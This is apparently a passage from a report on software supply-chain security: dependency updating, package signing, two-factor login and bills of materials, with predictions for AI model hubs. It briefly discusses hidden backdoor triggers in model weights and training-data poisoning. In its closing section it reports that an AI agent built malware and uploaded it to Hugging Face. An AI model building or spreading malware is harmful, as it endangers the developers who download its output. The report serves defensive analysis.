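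Sonatype blames habits and incentives. Developers copy an old pinned version from one project to the next, no team feels responsible for a transitive dependency, and managers reward new features more than maintenance. This interpretation comes from a company that sells tools for managing dependencies, but it fits the evidence that projects accumulated more known flaws when they pinned versions and never updated them.

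The harm also often falls on people who had no say in the decision. Someone who uploads a pickle file saves a few minutes but puts whoever opens it at risk. *Poison in the Well* (Lohn, 2021), a policy paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives the older example of OpenSSL, an encryption library that a handful of volunteers maintained. When a serious flaw in it became public in 2014, at least 44 of the 100 most popular websites were vulnerable. PyPI handled 2.56 trillion requests in 2025 but has only one full-time safety employee, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook (2026). On Maven Central, computers at three cloud companies account for 86% of downloads, though much of this traffic presumably comes from those companies' customers.

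Some evidence suggests that a lack of security knowledge matters too. In 2020, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft reported that 25 of the 28 organizations they interviewed lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. More recently, many respondents in a survey by Digregorio and colleagues trusted a Keras setting that Google's security team did not trust.

Ignorance can't explain why people kept downloading vulnerable versions of Log4j, a library that Java programs use to record events. In December 2021, the public learned that Log4j could run an attacker's code if it recorded a specially written line of text. The flaw made headlines worldwide, and the maintainers released fixes within weeks. Early in 2022, nearly half of all downloads were still of vulnerable versions, according to ITPro's *Nearly half of all Log4j downloads remain critically vulnerable*.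 Cloud Wars reported that the share was one in four a year after the disclosure, and Sonatype put it at 13% in 2025, or more than 42 million downloads.

Download counts don't measure the number of users, and Sonatype's figures seem inconsistent. If the 42 million vulnerable downloads are 13% of the total, Log4j had about 320 million downloads in 2025, but the same report gives 619 million for Log4j releases that no longer receive support. The two figures must count different things. The decline is still informative, because all three percentages come from Sonatype's data on Maven Central. Although the flaw was famous and the fix was free, the vulnerable share of downloads took about a year to fall from half to a quarter, and roughly three more years to fall to an eighth.

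### What happened when signing was optional

PyPI once let maintainers upload signatures made with PGP, an encryption system from the 1990s. It stopped showing the signatures on its web pages in March 2018 and stopped accepting new ones in May 2023. Stufft (2023) reported in *Removing PGP from PyPI* that maintainers had uploaded about 50,000 signatures in three years, using 1,069 keys. Only 36% of the keys could support a meaningful check, because the others had expired, were missing from the main public directories or weren't properly tied to an identity. Even if those keys had made every signature, the signatures would have covered only 0.3% of the files uploaded in that time.

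GPG signing was already rare before PyPI began to discourage it. In 2016, only about 4% of projects had signatures listed. One reply in *GPG Signature support removed from PyPI*, a discussion among Python developers, objected that people avoided signing partly because PyPI's administrators had hinted for years that they would remove it, which is a fair point about the last few years.

For *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, Taylor Schorlemmer and colleagues compared PyPI with three other services. They looked at packages, container images and models that had at least five versions between 2015 and 2023. The table shows the results for 2023.

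| Registry | Policy | Signed | Valid signatures, among those signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | Required since 2005 | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub | Optional, with a built-in tool | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI | Optional, then ended in May | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face | Optional, with no stated position | 0.1% | 23.9% |

Maven Central's signing requirement got almost everyone to sign, but more than a quarter of the signatures failed a check. Some maintainers had signed with expired keys. Docker Hub had few signatures, but none were invalid because its tool doesn't let people upload a bad one. A mandate seems to increase the number of signatures, and good tools make them usable.

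The four registries differ in more than their rules, so this comparison isn't a controlled experiment. Java has many corporate users, who might sign more anyway. On Hugging Face, the researchers counted signed commits, which are less useful for checking a whole model. But these differences can't explain a roughly hundredfold gap in signing between Maven Central and the next registry.

Schorlemmer and colleagues also checked whether attacks or government action had persuaded maintainers to sign. A break-in at Docker Hub in April 2019 forced more than 100,000 users to secure their accounts but had little visible effect on signing. Signing on Docker Hub increased at the start of 2020, a few months after the site began displaying more information about each image. Signing showed no clear change after the SolarWinds attack or the US executive order on software security that followed it in 2021.

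SolarWinds is a weak test of whether maintainers learn from attacks. The malicious update had a valid signature, so a maintainer who followed the story closely could reasonably have concluded that signing would not have helped. The Docker Hub break-in is a better test. More encouragingly, outside Maven Central, a package with one signed version was about 40 times more likely than average to have its later versions signed. This might mean that starting to sign is the hard part, or that the few people who sign are unusually careful.

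### Two-factor login, Trusted Publishing and attestations

Two-factor login requires a second proof of identity after the password, such as a code from a phone. In May 2022, GitHub's *Software security starts with the developer* reported that only 16.5% of active GitHub users and 6.44% of npm users had turned it on. GitHub began requiring it for selected groups of contributors in March 2023. By April 2024, nearly 95% of contributors who received the requirement in 2023 had enrolled, according to GitHub's *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* (2024). GitHub had also improved the setup process, and requests for help with two-factor login fell by a third.

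PyPI took longer but applied its requirement more broadly. It introduced two-factor login in 2019, gave away 4,000 hardware security keys to maintainers of popular projects in 2022, and has required a second factor from everyone since January 1, 2024. Fiedler (2024), in *2FA Required for PyPI*, attributes the long preparation partly to concern for backward compatibility.

npm requires a second factor for publishing, but a maintainer can still use a token that skips it. Automated pipelines rely on such exceptions because they can't tap a security key. In August 2026 npm stopped accepting these tokens for changes to account settings, though not yet for publishing. *Two factor authentication across package registries* (2026), a survey of 25 services that distribute software, found only two that require a second factor from all publishers: PyPI and NuGet, the registry for Microsoft's .NET.

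A second factor also has to resist phishing. An attacker can set up a fake PyPI login page, pass the victim's password and six-digit code to the real site, and log in. A hardware key or passkey prevents this because it checks the site's address. PyPI (2025) reports that about 52% of active users have one of these, so nearly half may still depend on codes that a fake page can capture.

Trusted Publishing is still optional on PyPI. It accounted for about 10% of new files in February 2024 and more than 25% in October 2025, according to PyPI's *Trusted Publishing is popular, now for GitLab Self-Managed and Organizations* (2025). This is unusually high adoption for an optional security feature, probably in part because Trusted Publishing saves maintainers the work of storing and replacing a token. About 50,000 projects use it, roughly 6% of all PyPI projects, but many of the others are probably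 inactive.

Attestations on PyPI spread even faster. When the feature launched in November 2024, 20 of the 360 most popular packages had them, according to *PyPI now supports digital attestations*. In 2025, 17% of all uploads did. According to Sigstore, a project produces attestations automatically if it uses Trusted Publishing with the standard GitHub workflow. The maintainers behind that 17% mostly didn't have to decide anything, whereas those who used PGP had to create, publish and renew a key. The comparison can't separate the effect of the default from that of easier technology, but together they made an almost unused feature common within about a year.

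npm has a similar record of provenance that maintainers normally have to turn on, unless they use Trusted Publishing. A developer who checked the 50 most downloaded npm packages in April 2026 found it on only six, as *I audited the top 50 npm packages* (2026) describes. Some of the others may not have had a new release since the feature appeared in 2023. RedMonk (2026), an analyst firm, calls provenance and short-lived credentials "table stakes" across the major registries. This may be true of what registries offer, but not of what their most popular packages use.

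### Bills of materials and the rule that the US withdrew

The 2021 executive order told US agencies to ask their software suppliers for stronger security measures, including bills of materials. *Policy-driven Software Bill of Materials on GitHub* (2025) found that only 0.56% of the repositories it examined contained one that served a purpose such as checking for vulnerabilities or managing licenses. Many of these bills listed components with serious flaws that the repository owners had not addressed.

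This count misses bills of materials that companies send privately to customers. The order was also aimed at companies selling to the government, so most open-source maintainers had no duty to follow it. Still, *Beyond Compliance* (2026) cites interviews and a survey that also found limited use, and a study that found a growing trend on GitHub. *Software Bills of Materials in Maven Central* (2025) cites work describing adoption as limited but rising.

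In 2022 the White House's Office of Management and Budget went further and required agencies to obtain a form from each supplier stating that it followed secure development practices. This "attestation" was the company's own declaration, and a machine couldn't check it against the software. The office withdrew the requirement on January 23, 2026, complaining of "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" (Mayer Brown, *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda*, 2026). Agencies can now set their own requirements, so a supplier might face strict questions from one agency and none from another (Inside Government Contracts, *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement*, 2026).

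### What the rules now require

The European Union, by contrast, is adding security requirements. Its Cyber Resilience Act came into force in December 2024 and covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are exploiting, and they must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning about it. The main requirements start on December 11, 2027. Products will need secure default settings, and manufacturers will have to check third-party components and fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period, normally at least five years.

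Manufacturers will also have to keep a bill of materials covering at least the product's top-level dependencies. They don't have to publish it, and the minimum leaves out most of a typical dependency tree. If the developer's firm sells the complaint sorter in Europe, it will clearly have to list transformers. It is less clear whether the firm must list the model's weights or the dataset, because the law defines software as computer code. Volunteers who publish code without selling it are mostly exempt, so the law places the cost on companies that profit from their work. Most products on sale before the deadline won't have to meet the main requirements unless the manufacturer changes them substantially.

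Guidance written specifically for AI supply chains has no such force. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) first issued the eight-country document that New Zealand's NCSC also published, and its backers include the US National Security Agency and Britain's cybersecurity agency. It advises organizations to require bills of materials for both AI and ordinary software, keep a registry of tested and approved model versions, and put security duties into contracts with suppliers. It also advises them to test outside datasets in an isolated system before using them.

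Most of this guidance is sensible, but some of it is too optimistic. Its suggestion that users rebuild a model from its components and compare checksums rarely works, because training seldom repeats exactly. PyTorch's weights-only mode also cannot load some harmless models, although the guidance says safe file formats and loading modes "rarely have significant downsides". The advice to use safe formats is still right for most people.

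### Four predictions that could fail

The history of these remedies supports four predictions about AI supply chains. For each one, the table gives a result that would count against it by the end of 2028. The thresholds are judgment calls, but without them almost any outcome could seem to fit the predictions.

| Prediction | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Optional remedies stay rare | On a major model hub, publishers sign at least a quarter of new models although the hub neither requires signatures nor adds them automatically |
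| Changed defaults and mandates move most users | Most internet-facing Ray clusters running version 2.61 or later accept jobs without a token |
| Old unsafe files persist for years | Pickle-only repositories on Hugging Face fall below 40 million downloads a month, a tenth of the March 2025 level, without the hub blocking them |
| Attackers turn to maintainers' credentials as registries harden | In 2027 and 2028, lookalike names and new accounts cause more confirmed thefts from AI developers than hijacked official projects do |

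**Optional remedies.** The record predicts that few publishers will adopt a remedy that is optional. PGP on PyPI, provenance on npm and the tiny number of signed commits on Hugging Face in 2023 all support this prediction. Model signing now has better tools, but the clearest progress comes from NVIDIA signing its own catalog and Kaggle's experiment with automatic signatures, neither of which requires ordinary publishers to do anything. Trusted Publishing is the best reason to doubt the prediction, because it suggests that many more publishers might sign their models without a rule if signing saved them some work.

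Among past remedies, defaults and mandates have the strongest evidence from software, including two-factor login on GitHub and signing on Maven Central. In machine learning, only 9.3% of popular new repositories contain pickle files now that safetensors is the default on Hugging Face. But defaults work less well when they prevent people from doing what they want, as Ollama's local-only setting does. Ray's new default is a good test of this because it requires a token but still allows remote connections, so users have less reason to turn it off.

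The history of Log4j suggests that unsafe files will stay in use long after safer ones exist. Pickle-only repositories still had more than 400 million downloads a month two and a half years after the release of safetensors. Models could persist even longer than packages, since no update bot prompts developers to replace them. But models also become outdated quickly, whereas logging libraries rarely improve enough to make developers switch. A developer who switches to a newer model for better answers also gets rid of the old file, even without considering security.

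**Maintainers' credentials.** This is the least certain of the four. Expert Insights' *73% Surge in Malicious Open-Source Packages Signals Supply Chain Trust Crisis* reports that the security company ReversingLabs found a large rise in malicious packages overall but a substantial fall on PyPI. ReversingLabs attributes the fall to PyPI's two-factor requirement and Trusted Publishing. These make it harder to hijack an existing project, but a criminal can still open a new account, set up a second factor and upload a lookalike package, so some of the fall probably has other causes, such as PyPI's new checks for confusing names or attackers moving to npm.

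Recent attacks on AI projects fit the prediction. In both LiteLLM compromises, the attackers used stolen tokens, and the second attacker had to steal several because the company had tightened its release process. But event-stream's attacker gained a maintainer's rights in 2018 and ctx's attacker took over an account in May 2022, before most of these defenses existed, so attackers may have valued maintainers' access all along. The fake Privacy Filter also shows that lookalikes can still attract many people.

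Sonatype has recorded more than 1.2 million malicious packages since 2019, including 171,740 that self-replicating campaigns added to npm within a few months. Counting attacks by package would give each of these the same weight as the LiteLLM compromise. Counting confirmed thefts is better, though many victims never report them.

Registries are already adding a further barrier by letting maintainers approve releases before publication. Since May 2026, an npm project can hold each new version until a maintainer approves it with a second factor, even if the pipeline used short-lived credentials. LiteLLM's attacker approved the October release with a stolen token, which would not have been enough under such a system. Python developers began discussing a similar feature for PyPI in June. If it becomes common, attackers may put more effort into tricking maintainers into approving a bad release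 or, as at Ultralytics, altering a release that a maintainer already plans to approve.

### How well an earlier forecast did

Lohn's 2021 paper also warned that attackers would probably soon target machine learning's shared libraries, pretrained models and datasets. The forecast gave no dates or probabilities, which makes it easy to call correct, but later events fit some parts better than others.

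Lohn was right about libraries. The fake torchtriton package appeared 18 months later, followed by the attacks on Ultralytics and LiteLLM. Lohn also pointed out that machine-learning libraries often checked the models and data they downloaded with MD5, which researchers had broken years earlier, or didn't check hashes at all, which is still common.

Pretrained models did become a way to spread malware, but nearly all the malicious models found since the paper was published relied on ordinary code, an older kind of failure. The paper's section on models is about the failure that worried policy experts, which is hidden triggers in the weights, such as a rare pair of letters that makes a model misjudge a review.

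The record on dataset poisoning is less clear. The Australian Cyber Security Centre cites reports that attackers are already poisoning training data and that several organizations have been victims, but it doesn't name a case in its guidance. Carlini and colleagues found no sign of an attack on the image datasets they investigated. Lohn also expected Chinese and Russian government hackers to be among the main attackers. So far, the best-documented attacks on AI projects look like the work of criminals seeking passwords, keys and cryptocurrency, although a successful spy would be harder to notice.

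The paper accidentally contains an example of name confusion. To show how widely developers rely on shared libraries, its table lists about 4 million monthly PyPI downloads for TensorFlow and only 15,798 for PyTorch. PyTorch's package on PyPI is called `torch`, and `pytorch` is a placeholder with a notice that the name is wrong, so the PyTorch figure is almost certainly the placeholder's download count.

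### Why the past may be a poor guide

The claim that machine learning repeats old mistakes is easy to illustrate but hard to test, because people remember spectacular failures. A fair test would start with a complete list of old software failures and count how many did not return. Some older lessons did carry over. For example, Hugging Face put owners' names in front of model names from early on, which avoided some of the confusion that PyPI allows. Security companies also publish much of the evidence, and they have more reason to investigate a new attack than a remedy that worked.

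AI could also change how quickly people find and fix flaws. In November 2026 an AI agent built malware and uploaded it to Hugging Face, though it infected its own machine first. AI can also help defenders. Hackread's *Patch Now* describes a serious flaw in Apache Struts, a framework for building Java websites, that the AI system Zast AI found before it was disclosed in early 2026. The maintainers could then warn users. But finding the flaw faster did little for people who were not going to update, and 98% of Struts downloads were of versions that no longer receive support, including about 387,000 downloads in one week. (The article mistakenly gives this figure as 387,000 users.)

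Coding agents might eventually do the updating, but they aren't reliable at it without current information. When Sonatype tested a leading language model, about 28% of the upgrades it recommended were to versions that didn't exist. Sonatype has an interest in this result because it sells a product that supplies current version information. These mistakes usually cause only installation errors, and an agent that can look up the real versions should avoid most of them. If agents routinely replace old dependencies and test that programs still work, old unsafe files could disappear much faster than vulnerable versions of Log4j did.
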